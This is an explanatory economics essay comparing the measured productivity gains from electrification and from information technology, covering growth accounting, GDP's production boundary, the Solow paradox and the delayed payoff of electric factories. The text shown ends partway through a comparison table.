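# Productivity gains from information technology and household electrification, and what they imply for AI forecasts

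## What does it mean to say that information technology lagged household electrification?

Household electrification is the spread of wiring, electric lights and appliances through private homes. In the United States, it happened mostly between 1900 and 1950. Information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment, reached American firms in the 1950s and homes mainly from the 1980s. Economists study both episodes for clues about how fast artificial intelligence will raise output, save time and change jobs.

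Electricity and IT are the usual examples of a general purpose technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, take their definition from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who say that such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps getting better and cheaper, and makes it easier to invent other things. Most technologies do a little of each, so the label is a matter of degree. On Jovanovic and Rousseau's measures, electricity spread more evenly through industry, while computers improved far faster. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about 10 times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computing became about 10,000 times cheaper in the four decades after 1960.

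The claim that IT lagged household electrification conflates electric power in factories, electric power in homes, and computers in both places. Productivity statistics cover these very unevenly, so testing the claim requires knowing what the statistics include.

### Output, productivity and growth accounting

*Fundamental Concepts* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2019), part of the handbook to the US national accounts, defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the market value of the goods, services and structures that the economy produces in a given period. That value can rise because output or prices rise. Statisticians separate the two with a price deflator, a price index used to convert spending into real output. If spending on washing machines grows by 10 per cent and their prices by 4 per cent, real output has grown by about 6 per cent. But if part of the price increase pays for better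 machines, and a machine of unchanged quality costs only 1 per cent more, real output has grown by about 9 per cent. A statistician who overlooked the improvement would miss a third of that growth. *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras* (Crafts, 2003) cites a US commission under the economist Michael Boskin, which thought that recent output growth might be understated by about 0.6 percentage points a year because of errors in measuring prices.

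Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook gives several reasons why it can rise, among them new technology, better skills, better management and simply more equipment per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined, so extra equipment alone does not raise it. Growth accounting connects the two measures. It splits the growth of output into parts:

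ΔY/Y = sK × (ΔK/K) + sL × (ΔL/L) + ΔA/A

Here Y is real output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. Δ means the change over a period, so ΔY/Y is the growth rate of output. The weights sK and sL are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they sum to 1. The last term, ΔA/A, is TFP growth. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate it by subtracting the capital and labour terms from output growth.

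In a hypothetical economy, capital earns 30 per cent of income and labour earns 70 per cent. Output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 4 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent. Capital contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points of output growth and labour contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points, which leaves 1.1 points for total factor productivity (TFP). Labour productivity grows by 3 − 1 = 2 per cent, of which 1.1 points come from TFP and 0.9 points from growth in capital per hour worked.

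The income shares are good weights only if markets are competitive, so that each input earns what it adds to output, and if doubling all inputs doubles output. Where those assumptions fail, the error becomes part of measured TFP, which also includes economies of scale, better management and the movement of workers to better uses. Crafts recalls that one economist called the residual the "measure of our ignorance". Errors in price indexes also affect measured TFP, sometimes in an unexpected direction, because a computer is one firm's output and another's input. Crafts cites estimates for Britain in 1989–98 in which poor price indexes for computers and software understated GDP growth by 0.3 percentage points a year but overstated TFP growth by 0.1.

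To study computers, economists split capital into computers and everything else and give each its own share of income. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, points out that an input with a small share adds little to growth even when its quantity rises quickly. For example, if computers earn 1 per cent of income and their quantity rises by 20 per cent a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Triplett also notes that if statisticians fully account for the higher quality of new machines, those machines raise labour productivity but do not by themselves raise TFP.

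### The production boundary

When a family washes its own clothes, it produces something useful that GDP doesn't count. Housework, do-it-yourself projects and the care of family members fall outside the production boundary, which defines the activities that count as output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis follows international practice in excluding this work, on the grounds that it is largely self-contained and that including it would make the accounts less useful for purposes such as studying business cycles.

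The rules for what counts as production are odd in places. Food that a farm family grows and eats counts, and so does the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which statisticians have to estimate. *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (Ramey, 2008) points out that a maid's wages count, but the same cleaning by an unpaid family member does not. Under the 2008 international rules, reproduced in CIS-Stat's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, software and other "knowledge-capturing products" that households make for their own use are also excluded. Economists call the unpaid work home production. Ramey's definition, which goes back to Margaret Reid in 1934, covers unpaid work by and for members of a household that market goods or paid services could replace.

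Suppose, with invented figures, that a family buys an American-made washing machine for $500, spends $20 a year on electricity for it, and cuts its laundry time from five hours a week to two. GDP includes the $500 once, as consumer spending, and the $20 every year. It does not include the clean clothes or the 156 hours a year that the family saves. If the family had been paying a laundress $200 a year and now lets her go, measured output falls by $180 in each later year until she finds other work.

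When a commercial laundry buys the same machine, the purchase counts as investment, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis treats equipment as an asset when a business buys it and as consumption when a household does. The laundry charges for its washing, so the washing counts as output, and output per hour rises if each load takes less labour.

A free web search at home is like a family's washing machine, except that the household pays nothing for the search itself. The national accounts include the computer and the internet subscription as consumer spending, and advertisers pay the search company, but the answer and the minutes saved have no entry of their own. Statisticians do make an exception for free bank services, whose value they estimate from the interest that depositors give up.

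In both examples, GDP also leaves out consumer surplus, the value that users get from a good beyond what they pay for it. If the family would have paid $2,000 for its $500 machine, its surplus is $1,500. For a free search, the whole value is surplus. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the US consumer surplus from tools such as ChatGPT at $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. The researchers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up all such tools for a month, then multiplied the average by the number of users. That average is far above the median answer, which suggests that a small group of users gets much of the benefit.

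### Factories, homes and computers

Factory electrification is the easiest of the cases to measure. A manufacturer buys motors as investment and sells what they help to make, so a gain can appear in GDP, labour productivity and, if the same inputs yield more, TFP. US manufacturing productivity grew faster after the First World War, and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes this to a new kind of factory organised around electric power. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) reports that manufacturing TFP grew by 0.5 per cent a year in 1899–1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year in 1919–29.

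Factories also used most of the electricity. According to the historical series in the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*, American industry consumed 31.5 billion kilowatt-hours in 1920 and homes 3.19 billion, a ratio of about ten to one. The ratio fell to under four to one by 1940 and to one and a half to one by 1970. People who speak of the productivity gains from electricity in the 1920s mostly mean gains in factories.

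GDP includes the appliances and electricity a family buys, but not what the family produces with them at home. Some of the gain can still reach GDP indirectly. Companies that build appliances or generate power may become more efficient. A woman who spends less time on laundry may take a paid job, which raises GDP, but growth accounting records her hours as additional labour rather than higher productivity. The headline US productivity figures cover only the business sector, which excludes households and the paid servants who work in them. Statisticians estimate household output mainly from pay, so it moves with labour input and would show little or no productivity growth even if households became more productive.

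Computers fall on both sides of the boundary. Those used at work count as investment, as does software, which the US accounts have included since 1999. The resulting productivity gain will appear in the statistics if statisticians can measure what the firm sells, but Triplett warns that output is hard even to define in some of the industries that use computers most, such as finance and insurance. The accounts treat a computer at home the same way as a washing machine.

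The claim therefore compares information technology, whose benefits are in large part measurable, with household electrification, whose benefits the standard productivity figures mostly exclude. Because those figures contain no household series, they can't show that computers lagged behind electrification in the home. A like-for-like comparison has to match computers at work with motors in factories, and home computing with home appliances, using a different measure for each pair.

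### Dates

The table below gives the main American dates. Some come from two further sources, the Census Bureau's *History and the Census* and Buteau's *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, which summarizes work by the economic historian Paul David.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1882 | Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opens in New York with 59 customers | Census Bureau |
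| 1894 | Electricity supplies about 1 per cent of horsepower in the median manufacturing industry | Jovanovic and Rousseau |
| 1899 | 3 per cent of residences have electric light; motors provide under 5 per cent of factory drive | Buteau |
| After 1915 | Separate electric motors spread widely in factories, and household appliances begin to appear | Jovanovic and Rousseau |
| 1929 | Nearly 70 per cent of households have electric service | Jovanovic and Rousseau |
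| 1940 | 78.7 per cent of occupied homes have electric light | Census Bureau |
| 1952 | Mainframe computers correctly forecast the presidential election | Jovanovic and Rousseau |
| 1971 | Intel introduces the 4004 microprocessor | Jovanovic and Rousseau |
| 1980s | Affordable personal computers go on sale | Jovanovic and Rousseau |

Generative AI came to wide public attention with ChatGPT in November 2022, so its record is only about four years long.

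National averages hide a large gap between cities and farms. In 1932 more than 80 per cent of urban dwellings had electricity, compared with 11 per cent of farm dwellings. Connection rates also do not show appliance ownership, since many families had electric light well before they owned appliances such as washing machines.

Jovanovic and Rousseau date the "arrival" of each technology to the year when it reached 1 per cent of the median industry's horsepower or capital, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for IT. Counting from those years, they find that households adopted the personal computer about as fast as electricity, but firms adopted computers more slowly than they had adopted motors. So if "lagged" refers to adoption, the household evidence gives little support to the claim that IT lagged.

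### A later gain, a smaller gain or a less visible one

The testable version of the premise is that Americans waited longer for the benefits of IT than for those of electricity in the home. People who find the premise plausible may be thinking of a gain from IT that came late, was small, or was missed by the statistics.

Whether a gain came late depends on the start date chosen. The manufacturing surge that began in 1919 came 25 years after Jovanovic and Rousseau's date for electricity, and IT's contribution to US growth jumped in about 1995, 24 years after their date for IT. The delays are 37 and 43 years if counted from Pearl Street in 1882 and the mainframes of 1952. The two delays are similar on either count, but both concern business. Measuring the delay for homes requires knowing when housework hours fell, and the best evidence for that is the time diary, in which a person records their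 activities through the day in short intervals.

A gain can also be small without being late. This is closer to what troubled Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts finds that IT added about 0.7 percentage points a year to US growth from 1974 to the mid-1990s, and more than double that in the late 1990s. Before the 1920s, electricity contributed only about half as much as IT did in its own early decades. It took the factory surge of the 1920s for electricity to contribute more than IT did at any time before the mid-1990s. Crafts concludes that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers so soon.

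The figures make the comparison look more precise than it is. Statisticians have quality-adjusted prices for computers but not for early electrical equipment, which favours IT. However, Crafts chooses assumptions that favour electricity, such as applying its 1925 share of the capital stock to the whole period from 1899. The estimate assumes that electricity brought no wider TFP gains outside manufacturing. It is decent evidence that IT did no less for measured growth than electricity had at a similar stage, but it leaves out the hours that electricity saved families.

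If household electrification substantially cut unpaid housework, most of the benefit fell outside GDP's production boundary and would never have appeared in the productivity figures, however large or early it was. The gains from workplace computers did eventually appear there, so household electrification would seem to lag information technology if judged by GDP alone.

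## How weak was the productivity payoff from computers?

In a *New York Times* book review of 12 July 1987, Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His preceding sentence, which Triplett reprints, is about more than computers and says the book's authors were somewhat embarrassed that productivity growth had slowed everywhere during what people felt to be a technological revolution.

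The remark therefore combines two puzzles: why computers added so little to growth, and why productivity growth fell at all. The economist Zvi Griliches wanted to keep them separate and said the slowdown was "not a computer problem". Computers could have added little for reasons unrelated to the slowdown.

### The official figures

The table gives average annual growth for American businesses outside farming. The labour productivity column averages the yearly rates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*. The TFP column uses the same agency's index, which the St. Louis Fed's FRED database republishes as *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

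| Period | Labour productivity, % a year | TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1973–95 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2004–19 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The productivity slowdown of the 1970s came from a fall in TFP growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* shows that growth in capital per hour added 0.9 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in 1960–73 and 1.0 points in 1973–81. Between the two periods, TFP growth fell from 2.0 per cent a year to zero, so a lack of new equipment did not cause the slowdown.

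Economists in the 1990s had lower productivity estimates than those in the table. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) cites official estimates for 1988–96 of 0.83 per cent a year for labour productivity and 0.11 per cent for TFP. The series in the table now give about 1.6 and 0.5 per cent for those years. The 1999 decision to count software as investment is probably one reason for the change. The revisions remove roughly half of the shortfall that David saw between those years and the postwar boom, so part of the paradox came from the early data, but the rest of the slowdown remains.

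### Why a fast-growing input added so little

Daniel Sichel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, argued that computers were still too small a part of the economy to do much for growth. Sichel estimated that, after allowing for better quality, the input of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year in 1987–93 and that of software by about 15 per cent. Hardware earned about 0.9 per cent of income and software about 0.7 per cent, which gives these contributions to growth:

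Hardware: 0.009 × 17 = 0.153 percentage points a year

Software: 0.007 × 15 = 0.105 percentage points a year

Together: 0.258, or about 0.26 percentage points a year

Labour productivity growth fell by 1.3 percentage points after 1973. Computers would have had to contribute six times as much as they did to offset the fall.

Computers were a small share of business capital, even though they were on so many desks. Bakos (1998), in *The Productivity Payoff of Computers*, a review of Sichel's book, reports that they made up only 2 per cent of the stock of business equipment and structures in 1993. Triplett notes that information-processing equipment made up 34 per cent of business spending on equipment in 1997, but production depends on the whole stock of capital rather than on one year's spending. Computers were a small part of that stock because firms had been accumulating buildings and other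 machinery for decades, and they threw computers away after a few years. Keeping the old ones would hardly have helped, since on Triplett's figures for processing speed it would have taken about 450 personal computers from 1978 to match one from 1994.

Sichel assumed, rather than measured, that computers brought the same net return as other capital, around 12 per cent a year. Bakos objects that studies of individual firms suggest a return twice as high. Doubling the return would not double Sichel's estimate, however, because a computer's income also has to cover its rapid loss of value. If computers lose 25 per cent of their value each year, $100 worth must bring in $37 a year to yield a net 12 per cent, and $49 to yield 24 per cent. Doubling the net return therefore raises computers' income share by only a third, and Sichel's estimate rises from 0.26 points to about 0.34. Triplett reports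 that in similar tests by Sichel and Stephen Oliner for an earlier period, higher assumed returns raised the contribution of computer hardware from about 0.2 points to 0.3 or 0.4.

Broader definitions also give somewhat larger numbers. Oliner and Sichel credited all information-processing equipment with 0.35 points a year in 1980–92. Crafts's estimate of 0.7 points for 1974 to the mid-1990s is higher partly because it covers IT as a whole. None of these figures is large enough to offset the slowdown.

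David accepts the arithmetic but thinks it leaves the harder puzzle unsolved, because a small share for computers cannot explain why TFP growth collapsed. He adds that this kind of growth accounting assumes computers benefit only the firms that buy them. That would be odd if true, because a general purpose technology should help other firms too.

### The explanations that survived

Triplett weighed the small-share answer against six others. He rejected the claim that official price indexes for computers fell too fast, which would mean that much of the computing power in the statistics did not exist. The usual argument for this claim was that people bought faster computers but typed letters no faster. Triplett replied that buyers pay for the capacity whether or not they use it, and that statisticians in France had found similar price declines. Another critic argued that the software sold with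 each computer improved more slowly than the hardware, so the indexes overstated the gain in quality. Triplett showed that the indexes fell too slowly, because statisticians adjusted prices for speed and memory but not for better software.

A more promising explanation was that computers went to industries whose output statisticians measure badly. Over 70 per cent of private computer investment was in trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services. Triplett thought that mismeasurement probably did understate productivity growth, but by too little to explain the slowdown, because measurement should have worsened gradually and productivity growth fell abruptly. He gave some weight to benefits that statistics don't record, such as software that is more pleasant to use, but could not put a number on them.

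He doubted David's view, based on the history of electric motors, that economists only had to wait for the productivity gains. His reason was that the price of computing had fallen two-thousandfold in about 45 years, and nothing comparable had happened to the price of electricity.

Waste was harder to judge. Triplett cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that companies abandoned 42 per cent of their IT projects before completion. Managers may have been using good machines badly, in which case the gains were still to come, or they may have overestimated the machines and bought too many. Some uses may also have enriched one firm at another's expense, as when a trader profits from getting information faster without adding to total output.

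Triplett's favourite explanation was that people were counting new products when they should have looked at new products as a share of existing ones. If an economy starts with 100 products and its range grows by a tenth each year, it adds 10 products in the first year and 26 in the year a decade later. The average American grocery store stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. The second increase was larger in number, but it only doubled the range, while the first quadrupled it.

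This is a good argument against expecting a boom just because the shops are full of new products. It does not rule out a boom, and one was already under way when Triplett was writing. Of his seven explanations, the small share of computers best explains the years before 1995, and bad measurement of services partly explains them. The advice to wait proved sounder than he expected, as labour productivity grew by 3.1 per cent in 1998 and 3.8 per cent in 1999.

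### Making computers and using them

Information technology can raise productivity in the factories that make it and in the businesses that use it. A chip maker that gets more computing power out of the same labour, machines and materials raises TFP. An insurance company that buys computers containing those chips should raise its labour productivity, but not necessarily its TFP.

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, applied the method behind their earlier, sceptical estimates to the new data. Labour productivity growth was 1.04 percentage points a year higher in 1996–99 than in 1991–95. The breakdown that the San Francisco Fed (2001) took from their work is as follows:

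| Source of the acceleration | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More use of IT capital | 0.45 |
| More efficient production of IT | 0.37 |
| More efficient production of everything else | 0.30 |
| Other | −0.10 |

Using IT therefore contributed slightly more than producing it, and together they account for nearly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Oliner and Sichel put the share at about two-thirds in their summary, which refers to the production of computers rather than of IT in general.

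Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who had credited computers with only 0.12 percentage points of annual growth in 1990–96, saw firms as buying computers in place of labour and other equipment because computers were getting cheaper. On this view, the technical progress happens in the industries that make computers. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the computer-producing sector was less than 3 per cent of private GDP in the 1980s but supplied a third of the whole economy's TFP growth. By the early 2000s, according to *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, in the same publication, economists were coming to agree that falling IT prices were the key to the boom.

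Growth accountants calculate the 0.45 points for use by multiplying computer purchases by an assumed return, so the figure would be the same even if half the new computers had gone unused. That waste would show up instead as weaker TFP growth in the firms that bought them. But TFP growth outside IT production rose, which is some evidence that businesses were getting what they paid for.

A bigger difficulty is that the simple account, in which IT got cheaper and firms bought more of it, fits only the first half of the boom. After the dot-com crash, the contributions from making and using IT both fell, but labour productivity growth rose again, from an average of 2.8 per cent a year in 1996–2000 to 3.4 per cent in 2001–04. This was partly because businesses cut total hours each year from 2001 to 2003 while their output kept rising. They may also have been benefiting from earlier spending on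 training and reorganisation, as the productivity J-curve would predict.

### Evidence from firms and industries

Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt estimated the return on computers instead of assuming it. According to Bakos, they measured how sales or value added at 367 firms over 1988–92 varied with each firm's computers, other capital, IT staff, other labour and research spending. They found no shortfall in returns and, if anything, IT capital and IT staff brought in more than they cost. Frank Lichtenberg found much the same using data from other sources.

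These results are good evidence that computers helped the firms that bought them, but weaker evidence that computers raised productivity across the economy. Well-run firms may buy more computers, in which case some of the apparent return comes from good management. A firm may also gain by taking sales from its rivals, and those gains cancel out in the national total. The measured return may also include the return to retraining and new ways of working, which companies rarely record as investment.

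Industry-level data avoid some of these problems, because sales that move between rivals in the same industry cancel out. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* divides the private economy into 34 sectors and compares the eight heaviest users of computers with the rest. Within manufacturing, labour productivity before 1973 grew by 2.8 per cent a year in the sectors that later became heavy users and by 3.1 per cent in the others. In 1990–96 it grew by 5.7 per cent a year in the heavy users and by 2.6 per cent in the others.

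Outside manufacturing, where most of the computers were, the rates were almost the same, at 0.9 per cent a year against 0.8. This may be partly because of how output was measured. At the time, official statisticians estimated the growth of banks' output from the number of people that banks employed, so measured labour productivity in banking could not rise even if computers made staff more productive. But the same comparison of sectors found no relation between computer use and TFP growth either, in manufacturing or elsewhere. Computers seem to have raised output per hour as any other equipment would.

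Even the manufacturing result may partly reflect the making of computers, since computer makers are also heavy users of them. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues, found limited signs of faster productivity growth in the manufacturing industries that used IT most, and none after the late 1990s. Where productivity did rise faster, it was because output fell relative to the rest of manufacturing and employment fell even faster. This counts against the view that IT was transforming these industries, because a large fall in costs should let an industry cut its prices and sell more.

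The firm and industry results can both be right, because firms that used computers well could earn high returns while their industries gained much less. The evidence supports a moderate gain in labour productivity from using computers and a large gain in TFP from making them. The evidence that using computers raised TFP across the economy is much weaker.

### After 2004

The boom ended before the financial crisis of 2008. Between 1997–2005 and 2005–18, the contribution of capital per hour to labour productivity growth fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year, and TFP growth fell from 1.7 to 0.4 per cent. Syverson (2016), in *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth*, finds slowdowns of similar size in 28 of 29 other countries, which makes a purely American cause unlikely. He also attributes nearly half of the American slowdown to manufacturing, which includes chip and computer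 makers.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, find that semiconductors kept improving quickly and that IT still contributed significantly to growth, though without the extra boost of 1995–2004. Syverson suggests that the boost may have ended because businesses had used up the easy gains from IT, or because the best ideas had stopped spreading: the leading firms in each industry kept up their productivity growth in the 2000s, while most of the others slowed down. He does not think measurement error is the main cause.

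The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) sets out a related view, in which firms made a one-time gain by reorganising around the new technology, and productivity growth then returned to the slower pace of the 1970s and 1980s. The figures fit this quite well. By 2004, output per hour was about 15 per cent higher than it would have been if it had kept growing at its 1973–95 rate. The economy kept that gain, but the faster growth lasted only about nine years. Had it continued until 2019, output per hour that year would have been more than a quarter higher.

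The boom resolved the paradox only in the sense that it showed IT could produce a large, visible gain in productivity. Solow's remark had stopped being true by the late 1990s, but if it is about growth rates, it became true again after 2004. Growth has partly recovered since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity, output, and inputs* puts labour productivity growth at 2.1 per cent a year in 2019–24, up from 1.5 per cent in 2007–19 but still well below the pace of the boom.

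## Why did electric factories take decades to become more productive?

American manufacturers began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not start growing rapidly until after the First World War. In *Computer and Dynamo* (a dynamo is an electric generator), David offered this delay as a precedent to economists puzzled by Solow's remark about computers. He argued that factory owners gained little by just replacing steam power with electricity. The large gains came from factories designed around electricity, and manufacturers took about forty years to make that change.

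### From one steam engine to many motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners stacked machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine, and paid for walls strong enough to carry the machinery and shafting. They usually grouped machines by type, so a half-finished part might cross the building several times. To change or repair one section, they often had to stop the entire plant.

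The first electric motors left most of this in place. Jovanovic and Rousseau describe textile firms that used a motor to turn the old shafts. In group drive, which remained in fashion until the 1920s, each of several motors turned a shorter shaft that powered a group of related machines. David and Wright (2003) point out in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that factory owners often just added these motors to their existing equipment. The owners then had more capital in the same building, and materials still travelled back and forth across it.

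Unit drive gave every machine its own motor. Because wires can carry power anywhere in a building, owners could lay out their machines on a single storey, in the order the work passed through them. They no longer needed heavy shafts and belts, so they could put up lighter buildings. Materials moved faster, so the same machines turned out more goods and less half-finished stock piled up between them. Fewer workers had to carry things around, and when one machine broke down, the people at the next one could keep working.

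*Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) explains that factories also saved on generating equipment by buying their electricity. A factory that generates its own power needs an engine big enough for its busiest hour. A utility serves many factories whose busiest hours differ, so it can supply them all with less equipment in total.

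Unit drive saved capital as well as labour. This matters for measured total factor productivity (TFP), which extra equipment alone does not raise. David and Wright find that capital per unit of output rose in all 17 major manufacturing groups between 1899 and 1909 and fell in 15 of them in the 1920s. It fell most in the industries that electrified most, which is good evidence that electricity was at least part of the cause.

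### Why owners waited

Most owners already had a working factory. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old steam mill makes cloth at a running cost of 90 cents a yard. A new electric mill would run at 70 cents a yard, but repaying the cost of building it would add 25 cents, for a total of 95. The owner of the steam mill should keep it until it wears out. Someone with no mill should build an electric one, provided that a new steam mill would cost as much to build. Electricity could therefore be the better technology for decades while most existing owners were right not to adopt it.

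Electric power was also expensive at first. David and Wright stress that utilities' rates fell substantially relative to other prices from about 1914–17, when large regional power stations overtook the small generators that factories ran for themselves. They attribute the fall partly to politics, since utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could raise money to build wider networks. Unit drive also needed more motors than group drive. A 1923 study of Japanese spinning mills, which David and Wright cite, found that unit drive cost 10 to 27 per cent more to install, although the comparison left out what a mill could save on a new building.

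Even an owner with nothing to scrap might wait for a lower price. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, sets out a model in which every firm knows exactly what the new equipment costs and what it would save. A firm should buy when

annual saving = interest on the purchase price + expected fall in the price over the year

If the equipment costs $10,000, the interest rate is 5 per cent and the price is falling by 7 per cent a year, waiting a year saves a firm $500 in interest and $700 on the price, or $1,200 in total. A firm that would save $1,300 a year by using the equipment buys it at once. A firm that would save $1,000 waits about three years, until the price has fallen far enough, and one that would save $500 waits about twelve. Adoption in the model is gradual because firms differ in how much they would save, even though all of them are well informed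 and act promptly.

### When the gain should peak

David measures the spread of electricity by its share of the mechanical power in American factories. The share was under 0.5 per cent at the end of the 1880s, about 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. It passed one half around 1920, just as manufacturing productivity began to grow rapidly. David uses simple algebra to explain why the largest gains should come so late.

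Let D be the share of an industry's output that comes from the new method. The old method takes one hour of work per unit of output, and the new method takes 1 − δ hours, where δ is the saving. The industry's average is then

hours per unit = (1 − D) × 1 + D × (1 − δ) = 1 − δD

Output per hour is 1/(1 − δD). Its growth rate depends on how fast D is rising, written dD/dt:

productivity growth = δ × (dD/dt) / (1 − δD)

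David assumes that D follows a logistic curve, an S-shape in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. On such a curve dD/dt = g × D(1 − D), where g is a constant that sets the pace, so

productivity growth = gδ × D(1 − D) / (1 − δD)

The top of this fraction is largest at D = 0.5, when the most firms are switching. The bottom keeps shrinking as D rises, because the industry's average hours are falling and each further saving is a larger percentage of what remains. That moves the peak to the right. Setting the slope to zero gives 1 − 2D + δD² = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

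D = [1 − √(1 − δ)] / δ

The peak comes at D = 0.54 for a saving of 30 per cent (δ = 0.3) and at D = 0.67 for a saving of 75 per cent (δ = 0.75). If δ is a saving in all inputs together, the same formula gives the growth of TFP. In a fuller version, David also lets the new method improve as more firms gain experience with it, which moves the peak later still.

The table applies the formula to David's figures, with δ = 0.3. The 1919 and 1929 shares come from David and Wright.

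| Year | Electric share of factory power, % | Predicted productivity growth, % of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5 | under 2 |
| 1899 | about 5 | 16 |
| 1904 | 11 | 34 |
| about 1914 | 38 | 90 |
| 1919 | just over 50 | 99 |
| 1929 | nearly 80 | 71 |

The formula fits the early years well. It implies that an economist looking for the effects of electricity in 1899 would have found almost nothing, however good the technology was. But it predicts that growth would rise and fall gradually, and the actual rise was abrupt. By about 1914 the predicted growth rate was already nine-tenths of its peak, yet manufacturing TFP grew by only 0.2 per cent a year in 1909–19, and then by 5.3 per cent a year in 1919–29.

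David answers that the overall share of electric power is the wrong measure because it includes motors that merely turned old shafts. The motors that drove individual tools and machines mattered more. David and Wright add that the war may have held up investment in new factories, so that the delayed reorganisation happened all at once in the 1920s. Both points are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because using a different measure of adoption or allowing for a wartime delay can move the predicted peak by several years.

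The size of the surge is a bigger problem. If the new method saves 30 per cent of inputs, a rise in D from 50 to 80 per cent increases productivity by about 12 per cent. In the figures David and Wright use, manufacturing TFP rose by 76 per cent over the decade. For the spread of electricity alone to come close to that, the new method would have to save about four-fifths of all inputs. Either electric factories kept getting much more productive during the decade, or something else also raised productivity.

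### How much of the 1920s surge was electrical?

Crafts relies on an estimate by David and Wright that compares industries. TFP growth accelerated more in industries that adopted more unit drive, and the relationship implies that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points of the 5.3 per cent a year, a little under half. The estimate could be too high, because industries building new factories for other reasons would have installed unit drive in them anyway.

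David and Wright call a purely technological explanation "inadequate" and give the price of labour as the other main cause. European immigration averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut it off. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to general prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and tried harder to keep their workers. Many wanted high-school graduates, who could follow written instructions and keep learning new routines. Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading in these years, partly because Ford was open about how they worked.

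These changes are difficult to separate from electrification. An assembly line is easier to arrange when each machine has its own motor, and a stoppage on a line costs more, which makes reliable workers more valuable. During the surge, TFP growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups. That suggests a cause common to all of manufacturing, but expensive labour fits that pattern as well as electricity does.

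Part of the surge may have been an ordinary business upswing. Ristuccia and Solomou use a statistical filter to separate the trend in labour productivity from the cycle. They date most of the acceleration in the American trend to 1906–24 and treat some of the rapid growth of the 1920s as cyclical. On their figures, manufacturing output per hour grew by about 5 per cent a year in 1920–29, but the longer-run rate rose by only about 1 percentage point. This makes the electrical gain smaller and earlier than in David's account. The earlier, more gradual timing also better fits the diffusion formula, which implies a gradual acceleration beginning well before 1919.

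The same authors compare four countries:

| Country | Labour productivity growth in manufacturing, earlier period, % a year | Later period, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.3 (1889–1906) | 2.2 (1906–29) |
| Britain | 1.3 (1870–1913) | 2.5 (1929–37) |
| Japan | 0.9 (1896–1927) | 3.1 (1927–38) |
| Germany | 2.7 (1902–13) | 2.8 (1925–38) |

Ristuccia and Solomou find that the accelerations coincided with the spread of electricity, and that the United States accelerated first because it electrified first. Germany is the exception, because its factories did well between the wars but no better than in their good years before 1914.

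Britain is the most instructive case because it had both causes that David and Wright stress. Real wage costs in manufacturing rose about as fast there as in the United States between 1913 and 1924, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. Capital per unit of output fell in every British manufacturing group. Even so, manufacturing TFP grew only 1.9 per cent a year in 1924–37, up from 0.6 per cent before the war. David and Wright suspect that American firms gained more because they had long experience of managing expensive labour and a better supply of high-school graduates.

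The Japanese evidence is less clear. Many small Japanese workshops went straight from hand tools to electric motors, so electricity gave them their first powered machines rather than a better way to power existing ones. Estimates of when productivity rose are also hard to reconcile. David and Wright cite estimates that put manufacturing TFP growth at 4.3 per cent a year in the 1920s, about double the rate in the years before and after. Ristuccia and Solomou find that labour productivity barely grew between 1916 and 1927 and rose rapidly only afterwards.

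Electricity probably raised manufacturing productivity in most of these countries, mainly by saving capital. A surge as large as the American one seems to have required much more than electricity, and part of the American surge may have been recovery from a bad decade.

### The two eras compared

The full figures behind Crafts's comparison of electricity and IT are as follows:

| Technology and period | Contribution to US growth, percentage points a year | Share of growth in GDP per person, % |
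|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28 |
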